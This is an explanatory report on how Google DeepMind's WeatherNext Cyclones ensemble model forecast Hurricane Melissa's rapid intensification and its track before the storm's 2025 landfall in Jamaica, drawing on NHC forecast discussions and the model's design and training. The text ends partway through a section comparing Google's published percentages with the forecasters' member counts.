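# WeatherNext's forecast of Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification before its 2025 landfall in Jamaica

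## What happened to Hurricane Melissa, and why was its strengthening hard to forecast?

Hurricane Melissa formed in the central Caribbean Sea on 21 October 2025 and struck south-western Jamaica a week later with sustained winds of 185 mph. No stronger hurricane has hit Jamaica since records began. For its first four days Melissa was a lopsided tropical storm with winds of around 50 mph. It then strengthened from the bottom of the hurricane scale to the top in about 40 hours. A cyclone model from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had forecast days ahead that this strengthening was likely. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) used the model, now called WeatherNext Cyclones, alongside older kinds of model.

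NHC, in Miami, issues an official five-day forecast for each Atlantic storm every six hours. Human forecasters write it and publish a short discussion of their reasoning alongside it. NHC is also the World Meteorological Organization's regional centre for tropical cyclones, so nearly 30 countries, including Jamaica, depend on its forecasts. Each forecast mainly gives the storm's track, which is the path of its centre, and its intensity, which is its highest one-minute sustained wind in knots (1 knot is about 1.15 mph). The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes by intensity, from Category 1, which starts at 64 knots (74 mph), to Category 5, which starts at 137 knots (157 mph). A storm of Category 3 or above is a major hurricane.

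Forecasters work mostly from computer models. A physics model solves equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere, across the whole globe or, in finer detail, over one region. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Both kinds can produce an ensemble, which is a set of slightly different forecasts called members. The spread of the members shows the range of possible outcomes. Forecasters also combine several models into a consensus.

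### From a tropical wave to New Hope

Melissa began as a tropical wave, a trough of low pressure that travels west on the trade winds. According to the Weather Prediction Center's *Hurricane Melissa*, it left the coast of Africa on 13 October and reached the eastern Caribbean on the 19th. On the morning of 21 October, the fast-moving wave slowed down and a well-defined centre formed. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025) immediately classed it as a tropical storm with winds of 45 knots. It was never officially a tropical depression, the class below 34 knots, although Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026) begins its account with one.

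Melissa had still not strengthened by late on 23 October, when its estimated wind was 40 knots, lower than on the day NHC named it. It strengthened quickly from the 25th. CIMSS's *Melissa becomes a Hurricane southeast of Jamaica* (2025), from a satellite research institute at the University of Wisconsin, puts it at Category 1 at 18:00 UTC that day and Category 3 nine hours later. (UTC is five hours ahead of Jamaican time.) Melissa reached Category 5 early on 27 October while moving slowly west, south of Jamaica. It then turned north-north-east, peaked on the morning of the 28th and came ashore near New Hope at 17:25 UTC. It killed 45 people in Jamaica and went on to Cuba and the Bahamas.

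After each storm, NHC analysts review all the observations and produce a best track, their final estimate of the storm's position and strength. The last two rows below are post-storm values, and the earlier rows are the estimates forecasters had at the time.

| Time (UTC) | Stage | Wind | Pressure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Oct, 15:00 | Named as a tropical storm | 45 kt (50 mph) | 1003 mb | Real time |
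| 24 Oct, 03:00 | Nearly stationary, tilted | 40 kt (45 mph) | 1001 mb | Real time |
| 25 Oct, 03:00 | Still without a lasting eyewall | 55 kt (65 mph) | 993 mb | Real time |
| 26 Oct, about 05:00 | Major hurricane | 105 kt (120 mph) | 958 mb | Real time, from aircraft |
| 28 Oct, 12:00 | Peak | 165 kt (190 mph) | 892 mb | Post-storm |
| 28 Oct, 17:25 | Landfall near New Hope | 160 kt (185 mph) | 897 mb | Post-storm |

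The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) reports that Melissa's peak wind ties that of Hurricane Allen in 1980 for the highest on record in the Atlantic. Its landfall wind ties those of the 1935 Labor Day hurricane and Dorian in 2019. The National Hurricane Center estimated a landfall pressure of 892 mb in the bulletin announcing the landfall, *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). The post-storm report instead assigns 892 mb to the peak, about five hours before landfall, and 897 mb to the landfall itself. WBRZ's *Hurricane Melissa solidified in the history books* gives the same figures.

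NHC defines rapid intensification as a rise of at least 30 knots (35 mph) in a storm's maximum sustained wind within 24 hours. Melissa's wind rose by as much as 55 knots in 24 hours and 105 knots in 72 hours, according to NHC's Brad Reinhart in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. (The Watchers give the 24-hour rise as 83 km/h, about 45 knots, but this report uses NHC's own figure.) Hurricane Erin strengthened faster over a single day that season, gaining 75 knots in 24 hours in August, but Melissa strengthened for longer and kept strengthening until it reached the coast.

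### Warm water, wind shear and the core

A hurricane gets its energy from the heat of the sea. Wind evaporates warm seawater, and the vapour carries heat into the air. The vapour condenses in the thunderstorms around the storm's centre and releases that heat. The warmed air rises and the surface pressure falls, so more air spirals in at higher speed and evaporates more water.

A deep layer of warm water, 30–31°C at the surface, fueled Melissa. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) placed the storm over the highest ocean heat content in the Atlantic basin. The depth mattered because Melissa barely moved. A slow storm usually weakens itself by stirring up cold water from below, but the University of Miami researcher Brian McNoldy and others told Scientific American that the warm layer was thick enough to prevent this.

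Wind shear, a difference in the wind's speed or direction between the lower and upper air, held Melissa back. Shear pushes the top of a storm away from its base, so the thunderstorms release their heat to one side of the surface centre, where it lowers the central pressure much less. Early on 23 October, strong westerly shear had left Melissa's low-level centre nearly 100 miles west of its mid-level centre (National Hurricane Center, *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 8*, 2025). By late on the 24th, aircraft radar showed a gap of only 20–25 nautical miles between the surface centre and the centre several kilometres up (National Hurricane Center, *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 15*, 2025). The two measurements are not quite alike, but they show that the centres were moving closer together. The next morning the storm was close to upright, and within hours it was strengthening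 rapidly.

Once that process starts, it tends to feed itself. Before it began, The Eyewall's *Melissa continues to look like a slow-moving disaster*, a post on a weather forecasting site, described how the storm strengthens as it lines up vertically, and then benefits more from the low shear and warm water around it. This feedback is part of why the timing is so hard to forecast. A model that lines the storm up half a day too early or too late can miss the wind speed by a category or more, even if it gets the surrounding weather right.

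Melissa's surroundings were easier to forecast than its core. Shear, humidity and sea temperature vary over hundreds of miles, and by early on 23 October forecasters expected them to turn favourable and thought rapid intensification likely at the weekend. A storm's ability to respond to such conditions depends on its eyewall, the much smaller ring of thunderstorms that surrounds the calm eye and contains the strongest winds. Late on 24 October Melissa had no persistent eyewall, so the forecaster on duty expected rapid intensification to hold off for another 6 to 12 hours. On the morning of the 25th, an eyewall about 20 nautical miles across kept forming and breaking up. That afternoon an eye began to show in satellite images, and the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025) reported winds of 80 knots, with rapid intensification probably under way.

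The eye later shrank to 10 nautical miles (about 19 km) across. Contraction and strengthening go together because air speeds up as it spirals closer to the centre. Without friction, halving its distance from the centre would double its speed. A global model with grid points about 10 km apart has only roughly two across an eye this small, and cannot properly represent the thunderstorms around it.

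Changes in its core can also weaken a hurricane. In an eyewall replacement cycle, a second ring of thunderstorms forms outside the first and replaces it, and the wind drops for a time. On 26 October, when Melissa's winds were at 120 knots, National Hurricane Center forecasters thought a cycle was likely within a couple of days (*Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20*, 2025). The cycle never happened, and Melissa stayed near its peak strength until it reached the coast.

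Rapid intensification is also uncommon enough that a forecaster who predicts it whenever conditions look favorable will often be wrong. In the *Forecast Verification Report*, NHC's annual evaluation of its own forecasts, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) counted 23 episodes in the 2025 Atlantic season, or about one forecast in ten. That high share was the main reason NHC missed its accuracy target. Its intensity forecasts two days ahead were off by an average of 13.7 knots, against a goal of 10.

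### Weak steering

Hurricanes are steered by the winds around them, and for several days Melissa had very little wind to steer it. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), from the afternoon of 23 October, describes a storm between two ridges, or areas of high pressure. One, over the Lesser Antilles, steered it north-east, while the other, building in from Mexico, steered it south-west. The two roughly cancelled out, and Melissa drifted at 2 knots. Much of its recent movement had come from its centre dissolving and re-forming to the east and north, and no model reliably predicts where a centre will re-form.

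In weak winds like these, a storm's strength affects its path. A weak, tilted storm is shallow and moves with the winds near the surface, while a strong, upright one moves with the average wind through a much deeper layer. On 21 October, if Melissa organised quickly, as the US global model GFS predicted, it could turn north-east through a gap in the high pressure and cross Hispaniola, the island that Haiti shares with the Dominican Republic. If it stayed sheared and lopsided, it would probably stall and then drift west. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 2* (2025) gives this reasoning. *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 3* (2025), written by a different forecaster six hours later, also links the storm's path to its strength.

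Google DeepMind's account, published seven months later, pairs the storm's strength and track the opposite way. It describes the older models as divided between a weak storm that hits Haiti and a strengthening one that heads for Jamaica. The discussions of 21 October, in which the strong storm heads for Hispaniola, are better evidence of what forecasters thought at the time.

Melissa's behaviour then fitted neither branch very neatly. It stayed weak for its first four days, so it missed the early exit to the north-east and remained over some of the warmest water in the Atlantic until the wind shear eased. That early weakness is part of the reason it later became so strong. On the first day, forecasters had noted that the upper winds could become more favourable for strengthening if the storm was still in the Caribbean by the weekend.

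The intensity forecast also depended on the track. Mountains break up a hurricane's circulation and land cuts off its supply of heat, so a path slightly further north would have brought Melissa over Jamaica sooner and kept it weaker. By late on 24 October, several models had begun to predict lower peak winds, mainly because they now moved the storm near or over the island. The forecaster expected the centre to stay offshore for three days and therefore kept the predicted peak at 135 knots. The difference between these tracks was small compared with NHC's average five-day track error in 2025, which was 162 nautical miles, more than the length of Jamaica.

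### Track models and intensity models

To compare forecasts, NHC measures their skill, meaning how far they improve on a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a statistical model that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms behaved. If the baseline misses a storm's position by 150 miles and a forecast misses it by 60, the forecast has a skill of 60%, because its error is 60% smaller. A skill of zero means that the forecast was no more accurate than the baseline.

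Physics models have long tended to be better at forecasting either a storm's track or its intensity than at forecasting both. A global model covers the large wind patterns that steer a storm, but its grid is too coarse to resolve the core. A regional model has a fine enough grid to resolve the eyewall, but it covers a limited area and takes conditions at its edges from a global model. The scores for 2023 to 2025 mostly fit this pattern. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the global model of the European weather centre ECMWF was the best individual model for track in the Atlantic over those three years, but had little or no skill at intensity. The best individual models for intensity at most lead times (the interval between a forecast and the event) were two older US regional models, HWRF and HMON, which both ranked well down the list for track. However, one version of HAFS, the newer US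 regional model, came close behind the European model on track.

For most storms, forecasters can take the path from one set of models and the wind speed from another. This was less reliable for Melissa, because a model that underestimated the storm's vertical depth would also steer it with the wrong winds. On 23 October, forecasters cited the models' disagreement over that depth as one reason the predicted tracks were so far apart.

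Slow models also make forecasting harder. The GFS run that starts from noon UTC observations finishes at about 16:00 UTC, an hour after the official forecast is issued, so forecasters use the previous run and adjust it to match the storm's latest position and intensity. AI models run much faster. NHC first used them in its real-time work in 2025, though some models' forecasts did not reliably arrive on time. Google DeepMind trained its model on both global weather data and records of past cyclones so that one model could forecast both track and intensity.

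## How does the DeepMind model forecast a storm's path and strength?

The DeepMind model forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, and at each step it also maps the location and strength of tropical storms. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with about 180 million adjustable numbers called weights, which Google DeepMind set in training.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as applied to ordinary weather. Most public detail on the cyclone version comes from the *Peer Review File* of a paper its developers published in *Nature* in August 2026. The file contains the referees' reports and the developers' replies.

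### One forecast, step by step

The DeepMind model starts a forecast from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, which show how the weather is changing as well as its current state. The European weather centre ECMWF produces these snapshots by combining observations with a short forecast from its own physics model, so the DeepMind model still depends on a physics model for its starting point. Ferran Alet, one of the DeepMind model's developers, acknowledged this in an interview with Hunt (2026) in *Ask a Scientist*, describing physics models as "really good at telling us about the past and the present".

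Each snapshot covers the globe with a grid of about a million points spaced a quarter of a degree apart (about 28 km at the equator). At every point it gives the temperature, humidity and wind at 13 pressure levels and the height of each level, along with surface values such as sea-level pressure and sea surface temperature. The network also receives the time of day, the time of year, and fixed maps of land and terrain.

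The network first transfers all this to a coarser mesh of points spread over the globe. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a page on an outside developer's copy of the model, puts the mesh at 40,962 points. The network then passes information between neighbouring mesh points in 24 successive layers, so a ridge of high pressure over Mexico, for example, can affect the forecast for the Caribbean. Finally, it converts the result back to the original grid and outputs a forecast of the weather six hours later, made up of about 87 million numbers.

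To forecast further ahead, the program drops the older snapshot, adds the new forecast and runs the network again. Sixty rounds produce a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one of Google's TPU chips.

After two steps, the network works entirely from its own output, so errors can build up. Google DeepMind therefore finished by training it to forecast several steps in a row, covering up to two days for the weather-only version and up to three for the cyclone model. Alet and colleagues estimated that without this training, about one in a thousand 15-day forecasts ended in physically impossible weather. They found no such cases with it.

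The developers trained the network on two sets of weather data. They first used the larger set, ERA5, which is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to early 2018. They then used ECMWF's real-time snapshots from 2016 onwards, which resemble the data the model receives in operation. According to Hugging Face, the training data for the 2025 season's version ran to the end of 2024, so it did not include Melissa or the other storms of 2025.

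The model is fast, but its forecasts are still delayed, like those of the physics models described earlier, because it can't run until ECMWF's snapshot is available. The developers therefore adjusted the run from six hours earlier when they tested the model under operational conditions, as NHC does with other late models.

### Turning storm records into maps

The storm data come from IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks. Each entry is a table row with the time, position, maximum wind, central pressure and several measures of size. The archive covers nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). A network that works on global grids cannot use table rows directly, so the developers converted each row into a set of maps on the same 28 km grid.

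One of these maps shows where storms are. Its value is 1 at a storm's centre, falls smoothly around it in a bell-shaped mound and is close to zero over the rest of the globe. The mound ensures that a small error in position brings only a small penalty. If the map marked a single point instead, a forecast that missed by one grid point could score as badly as one that missed by a thousand kilometres. The developers gave the mound a scale of 120 km, wide enough to cover several grid points but narrow enough to keep neighbouring storms apart. They did not test other sizes because each test would have required retraining the model.

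Fifteen more maps give the storm's maximum wind, its central pressure, the distance from its centre to the strongest winds, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each of four quadrants. These maps have values only near a recorded storm centre, and training ignores the blank areas elsewhere. The network therefore learns to estimate how strong a storm would be if its centre were at a given point, while the mound map shows whether a storm is there. Melissa's landfall would appear as a mound near New Hope, with 160 knots on the wind map and 897 mb on the pressure map at the same place.

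Storms cover a tiny part of the globe, so ordinary weather could easily dominate training. To compensate, the developers gave much more weight to errors on the mound, wind and pressure maps.

A separate program, the tracker, identifies storms in the forecast maps. It finds peaks on the mound map, discards those below 0.3 (a threshold the developers chose by judgement) and links peaks that lie close together in successive steps into a track. It then reads off the wind, pressure and size at each centre. The tracker affects the intensity forecast as well as the track. A different version, which ran live from June to September 2025, produced similar tracks but less accurate values for the storms' attributes.

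### Fifty forecasts from one starting point

In 2025 the model produced an ensemble of 50 members for each forecast. The forecast probability of an event is the share of members in which it happens, so a 60% chance of Category 5 would mean that the storm reached that strength in 30 of the 50 members.

The members differ for two reasons. The first is that Google DeepMind trained four networks separately, each from different random starting weights. All four learned from the same data but ended up with somewhat different weights. Where they disagree, the data was not enough to determine the answer. Each member uses one of the four networks for its whole forecast.

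The other source of variation is a random change to the network's weights at every six-hour step. The program draws 32 random numbers and uses them to rescale and shift the signals inside every layer of the network. Alet and colleagues write this as a change in the weights:

θ = θ* + Δ · ε

Here θ* stands for the network's average weights and ε for the random numbers. Δ is a table of values, learned in training, that determines which weights change and by how much. Because the program samples a slightly different function each time, the developers call the method a functional generative network, or FGN. Some physics ensembles similarly vary the settings that represent small-scale processes such as individual clouds.

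An FGN applies the same 32 random numbers to the whole globe, so a change in one place comes with matching changes elsewhere. Adding separate noise at every grid point would be simpler, but the developers found that it tended to produce speckled, unrealistic weather. Alet and colleagues had not expected the shared numbers to work as well as they did, because training scores each point separately and does not guarantee that neighbouring points fit together. They suspect that learning how places vary together is the easiest way for the model to score well everywhere, since only 32 numbers control 87 million outputs.

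A Nature referee doubted that this would be enough. The developers responded with further tests, including forecasts of regional averages, in which the model did better than their earlier ensemble model, GenCast. They also acknowledged small flaws, including a faint honeycomb pattern in some of the weather-only version's humidity forecasts that matches the shape of the mesh.

All the DeepMind model's members start from the same two snapshots, whereas ECMWF's physics ensemble gives its members slightly different starting conditions to allow for errors in the estimate of the current weather. The first draft of the Nature paper suggested that the DeepMind model also accounted for this uncertainty, and the developers corrected it after a referee objected. The spread of the members probably still covers typical starting errors, because the network trained on snapshots that contained them. But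 the snapshots don't show how large those errors are likely to be on a particular day. That could matter for a storm like Melissa, whose centre kept dissolving and re-forming in its first days.

FGN is also faster than GenCast, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast. GenCast needs about 40 passes through its network for each time step, while FGN needs one. Alet and colleagues measured FGN as eight times faster, even though it has a larger network and takes twice as many time steps per forecast. By the 2026 season, Google DeepMind had increased the ensemble to 1,000 members, which take about 20 minutes to run on 256 chips.

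NHC's tables use the average of the members, which is convenient for comparing models. But when the members split into distinct groups, the average can hide the split and fall where hardly any member predicts the storm will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a comparison of AI models on tropical cyclones, describes such a split in ECMWF's ensemble for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025.

### How the training scores a forecast

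The training rewards accuracy and an honest amount of spread with a single number, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

In this formula, y is what actually happened, X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the model, and E is the average over many such draws. Lower scores are better. The first term measures how far the forecasts miss, and the second lowers the score according to how much they differ from each other.

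During training, the network makes two forecasts for each case and is scored on their average miss minus half the difference between them. Suppose the forecasts give winds of 90 and 110 knots, and the actual wind is 120 knots. They miss by 30 and 10 knots, an average of 20, and differ by 20 knots, so the score is 20 − 10 = 10. If both forecasts had been 100 knots, the average miss would still be 20, but the score would be 20 because the forecasts don't differ. Training therefore penalises two identical wrong forecasts more than two different ones with the same average miss.

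With forecasts of 100 and 130 knots, the average miss is 15 and half the difference is also 15, so the score is zero. Any two forecasts on either side of the true value get this perfect score, however far apart they are. Wild guesses still score worse on average, because the two forecasts are independent and often fall on the same side. Suppose the wind is 120 knots and a model gives 70 or 170 with equal probability. Half the time it will produce one of each and score zero. The other half, both forecasts will be 50 knots off in the same direction and score 50, so the average is 25. A model that gives 110 or 130 knots with equal probability averages only 5. Over many cases, a model gets the best possible score by giving each outcome its true probability.

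This kind of scoring suits forecasts of rapid intensification. If a storm is equally likely to stay at 50 knots or reach 130, a model trained to make a single forecast with the smallest squared error would predict 90 knots, which would be 40 knots off in either case. A model gets its best expected CRPS when half its members predict 50 knots and half predict 130. A forecaster can then see that a Category 4 hurricane is as likely as a weak tropical storm.

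### Why earlier AI models made storms too weak

Google's earlier AI weather models, GraphCast and GenCast, could forecast a storm's track well but underestimated its winds. They were trained on the ERA5 weather dataset, whose grid is too coarse to show an eyewall. Tracking software then took the highest surface wind on the grid as the storm's intensity. More training on the same data could not fix this, because its winds were too low. Mark DeMaria and colleagues documented the bias across several AI models. Meares (2025) writes in *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones* that forecasters "didn't fully trust them".

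The cyclone model learns intensity from best tracks instead, so it can forecast 140 knots on its wind map even if no point on its weather grid comes near that speed. The network can base this estimate on pressure, temperature, humidity and wind at every level, as well as the surface wind.

Forecasters can also correct some of the model's underestimate of wind speed afterwards. When the developers re-estimated GenCast's winds from its central pressures, using a known relationship between the two, its intensity forecasts improved greatly. *AIFS-TC* (2026) reports that a simple correction makes intensity forecasts from AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, competitive with the best operational ones.

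The developers argue that training one model on weather and storms together is better because storm records are scarce. A network trained only to estimate storm strength would have fewer than 5,000 storms to learn from. The joint model can also learn how the atmosphere works from nearly 20 terabytes of weather data and apply that knowledge to storms.

### Does the model simulate a hurricane's core?

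At each new step, the network receives the weather grid but not the storm maps, so a wind of 140 knots forecast in those maps has no effect on the weather that follows. A Nature referee thought the paper's claims ignored this limitation. The referee considered the system a global weather model with a storm diagnostic attached, and said the developers should not imply that it resolved a hurricane's inner structure. The referee also asked why the developers had trained the two parts together, when a separate program could estimate the storm's strength from a finished weather forecast.

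The developers accepted the description and changed their wording to say that the model "infers" a storm's strength. They also defended the joint training with two new tests. In one, they used conventional software to find storms on the weather grid, without using the storm maps. A network trained on storm records placed the storms more accurately than one trained without them, so the records had improved the weather forecast itself. The size of the improvement is less clear, because the developers called it significant in one reply and slight in another.

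The other test showed that the storm maps gave much better intensities than winds read off the weather grid. This is weaker evidence, because those winds were already known to be too low. The referee's alternative was a separate model that estimates intensity from a finished forecast. In their replies, the developers did not report directly testing such a model trained on the same storm records, but the referee was still mostly satisfied.

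The missing feedback matters for Melissa because the storm's strength affected which winds would steer it. The DeepMind model can represent that connection only through its weather grid, where the storm is broader and weaker than the real one. The storm on the grid is still recognisable, and conventional tracking software finds it in almost the same place as the storm maps do.

The network also estimates a storm's wind speed at each step without using its previous estimate. The referee worried that this could make the wind speed jump between steps, and a false rise of 30 knots in a day would count as rapid intensification. The developers replied that such jumps would have caused many false alarms in their tests, which they had not seen. They had deliberately left out the previous wind speed, partly because the estimates available in real time differ from the revised ones in the best tracks.

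Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is not yet known why a 28 km grid is enough for good intensity forecasts. Meteorologists had long assumed that a model needed a much finer grid. HAFS follows each storm with a 2 km grid, so one cell of the DeepMind model covers the area of nearly 200 HAFS cells. Google DeepMind reports that a smaller model with a 111 km grid also performs well.

The model may be able to forecast a storm's strength partly because the storm's surroundings strongly influence how strong it becomes. A coarse grid can show those surroundings, and the storm records show what strength usually goes with them. The developers think their results suggest that the weather grid contains enough information to estimate a storm's attributes. If the model relies on those surroundings, it should have more trouble with changes that begin in the core, such as an eyewall replacement cycle,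 and could represent them only as part of the spread between ensemble members.

Alet and colleagues also list sea surface temperature as an input, but not the temperature of the water below. The network therefore had no direct measurement of the deep warm layer beneath Melissa, though it may have learned from past storms that this part of the Caribbean can support very strong hurricanes in October.

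### One model, several names

The model has had several names, and sources from 2025 and 2026 often use different ones.

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| FGN | The method for producing ensembles; Google also uses the name for its general weather model |
| FNV3 | The cyclone model on Weather Lab, Google's public forecast website, in 2025 |
| GDMI | NHC's code for its adjusted version of the model's average forecast |
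| CycloneCast | The cyclone model in the first draft of the Nature paper |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | Google's current name for the cyclone model |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google's general weather model, with the same architecture but separate training |

It is unclear which version produced the forecasts for Melissa. According to Google DeepMind's August 2026 account, WeatherNext Cyclones "ran during the hurricane season" and WeatherNext 2 was a later update that went into operation in October. Melissa formed on 21 October, so the update may already have been in use. Google's *Release notes* date WeatherNext 2 to June 2025 and its first public release to 3 October, but don't mention a change to the cyclone forecasts.

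Hugging Face identifies WeatherNext Cyclones as the model that ran live in the 2025 Atlantic season, and Google's guide to Weather Lab lists it as the source of the site's cyclone tracks. But the developers say that a different tracker ran from June to September, which suggests that they changed the live system around the start of October. They may have replaced only the tracker, or the network as well. WeatherNext Cyclones is the more likely of the two candidates, but none of these sources names the network that was running between 21 and 28 October.

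The uncertainty makes little difference to how the model works, since the two networks share a design. Google's November 2025 *WeatherNext 2* announcement also credits the same technology for the experimental cyclone forecasts. The uncertainty matters more to anyone who wants to reproduce the Melissa forecasts. Google has released both models, but a new run of either could differ from what forecasters saw at the time, especially with a different tracker, so the downloadable archive of forecasts on Google's Weather Lab is a safer record.

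## What did the DeepMind model predict for Melissa, and when?

Just over three days before Melissa reached Jamaica, about 40 of the DeepMind model's 50 ensemble members showed it becoming a Category 5 hurricane. Melissa's winds were only 60 knots at the time. Philippe Papin, the National Hurricane Center forecaster on duty, reported the count in the discussion of 15:00 UTC on 25 October.

NHC forecasters mentioned the model in most of their discussions that week. These discussions are better evidence than later summaries because the forecasters wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. The forecasters didn't give the ensemble's average wind in knots, but they often said the official forecast was close to it, so the table uses the official peak at those times as a rough stand-in. A dash means the forecaster gave no such detail.

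| Discussion and time (UTC) | Hours before landfall | Strength of the members | Official peak close to the model's average | Path in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1, 21 Oct, 15:00 | 170 | – | – | Most members stay in the Caribbean |
| No. 5, 22 Oct, 15:00 | 146 | – | – | Average turns north-east; many members hit Hispaniola |
| No. 9, 23 Oct, 15:00 | 122 | – | – | Average crosses Jamaica |
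| No. 10, 23 Oct, 21:00 | 116 | All 50 reach Category 3 or above | 125 kt | Average jumps to the south-west |
| No. 11, 24 Oct, 03:00 | 110 | – | – | South of Jamaica, then north near or west of its western end |
| No. 13, 24 Oct, 15:00 | 98 | All 50 reach Category 4 or above | 130 kt | – |
| No. 14, 24 Oct, 21:00 | 92 | Most reach Category 5 | 135 kt | – |
| No. 16, 25 Oct, 09:00 | 80 | 41 of 50 at Category 4 or 5 by the afternoon of 27 Oct | – | – |
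| No. 17, 25 Oct, 15:00 | 74 | About 40 of 50 reach Category 5 | 135 kt | West or west-south-west at first |
| No. 18, 25 Oct, 21:00 | 68 | Four-fifths reach Category 5 | 140 kt | Slightly south of west at first |
| No. 21, 26 Oct, 15:00 | 50 | – | 140 kt | Wide spread in timing after Jamaica |
| No. 22, 26 Oct, 21:00 | 44 | 48 of 50 reach Category 5 | – | – |

The hours are counted from each discussion to landfall at 17:25 UTC on 28 October. The model runs were older than the discussions. For example, at 21:00 UTC on 24 October, Papin described a run that started from conditions at 12:00 UTC that day, 101 hours before landfall.

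### Where the storm would go

The model's track forecasts were unsteady at first. On 21 October, a week before landfall, most of its ensemble members kept Melissa in the Caribbean, as did most members of the GFS and ECMWF ensembles. A day later, its average track turned north-east and a "significant fraction" of its members took the storm into Hispaniola, as Papin noted in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5* (2025). The GFS also predicted this turn. Most other models kept the storm further west, closer to its actual track.

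On 22 October the DeepMind model was wavering over where Melissa would go, and in the discussions behind the table, forecasters cited no Category 5 odds from it until the 24th. Later accounts leave this out. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the models disagreed a week before landfall, and that the DeepMind model was one of those that correctly predicted both the path and the Category 5 strength. Google DeepMind contrasts its model with traditional ones that "wavered" over the storm's path.

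On the morning of 23 October, the model's average track crossed Jamaica, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 9* (2025). That afternoon it shifted from the north-eastern side of the range of models to the south-western side, close to ECMWF's forecast. According to the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 11* (2025), by that night the track passed south of Jamaica and then turned north, near or west of the island's western end. Melissa followed much the same path before coming ashore in the south-west, so the forecast track was roughly correct about four and a half days before landfall.

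The models disagreed again on 25 October. ECMWF's physics model and HAFS forecast that Melissa would drift west-north-west towards Jamaica over the next day or so, while the DeepMind model and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast movement west or slightly south of west. The position given 36 hours later in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 23* (2025) was about 140 nautical miles further west and 12 further south. The AI models had predicted the direction correctly, which also helped the intensity forecast.

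The model's members differed much more on timing. On 25 October, their forecast positions for Melissa four days ahead ranged from inland over Jamaica to the Atlantic north-east of Cuba. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 21* (2025) describes a spread that was still wide a day later, with members south of Cuba, over eastern Cuba and near the Bahamas for the morning of 29 October. Melissa made landfall at Chivirico, in eastern Cuba, on the 29th, near the middle of that range.

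Forecasts of the Jamaican landfall tended to be early. On 25 October, nearly all the reliable models predicted landfall in 60 to 72 hours, but it took 74. Even on the 27th, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025) gave an official track, based partly on the DeepMind average, that put the centre near or over Jamaica late that night or early the next morning. Melissa made landfall at 12:25 p.m. Jamaican time on the 28th.

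The ensembles agreed closely on the path by then. A Google Weather Lab map in The Eyewall's *Hurricane Melissa becomes the season’s third category 5 storm* shows European and AI ensemble members crossing western Jamaica and passing very near Santiago de Cuba. Chivirico is on the coast west of that city.

Over the whole storm, the DeepMind model's average track was considerably more accurate than that of any other individual model, according to Reinhart. It matched the official forecast or did slightly better. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) puts the official forecast's average five-day error at around 100 nautical miles, about half the recent norm, so the model's error was probably similar. An error of that size is excellent for such a slow, erratic storm, but it is still most of the length of Jamaica and could put the centre past either end of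 the island.

### How strong it would become

On the afternoon of 23 October, when Melissa's winds were 40 knots, all 50 members of the DeepMind model's ensemble predicted that it would become a major hurricane. The next morning, every member predicted that it would reach Category 4 or above, and Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025) that the main doubt was when the rapid intensification would start. The storm's structure improved during the day, and by the afternoon most members predicted Category 5, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 14* (2025).

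The next morning, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 16* (2025) reported 41 members at Category 4 or 5 by the afternoon of 27 October. That count excluded any member that reached Category 4 later, which may explain why it was lower than the previous day's 50 out of 50. Papin's count of about 40, six hours later, instead covered members that reached Category 5 at any point in the forecast. Papin added that earlier runs had been similar, and the share was still four-fifths in the next discussion.

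By 21:00 UTC on 26 October, 48 of the 50 members predicted Category 5, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 22* (2025). This was a much easier forecast than the previous day's, when about 40 members had predicted Category 5. Melissa's winds were now 125 knots and had to increase by only 12 knots to reach that category, compared with 77 the day before. Melissa reached Category 5 by 09:00 UTC on 27 October, 42 hours after Papin's first count, according to aircraft measurements in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24* (2025).

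These counts show how many members passed the Category 5 threshold, but not by how much. The model's average stayed close to the official forecasts, which had peaks of 125 to 140 knots, while Melissa peaked at 165. Averaging accounts for some of the gap, because members reach their peaks at different times. If one member peaks at 140 knots while another is at 110, and a day later their winds are reversed, their average is 125 at both times, although both reach Category 5. Forecasters did not report the winds in the strongest members, so it is unclear whether any came close to 165 knots.

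### Do Google's percentages match the forecasters' counts?

In its May 2026 post, Google DeepMind reports higher odds for a narrower event. It says the model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead.

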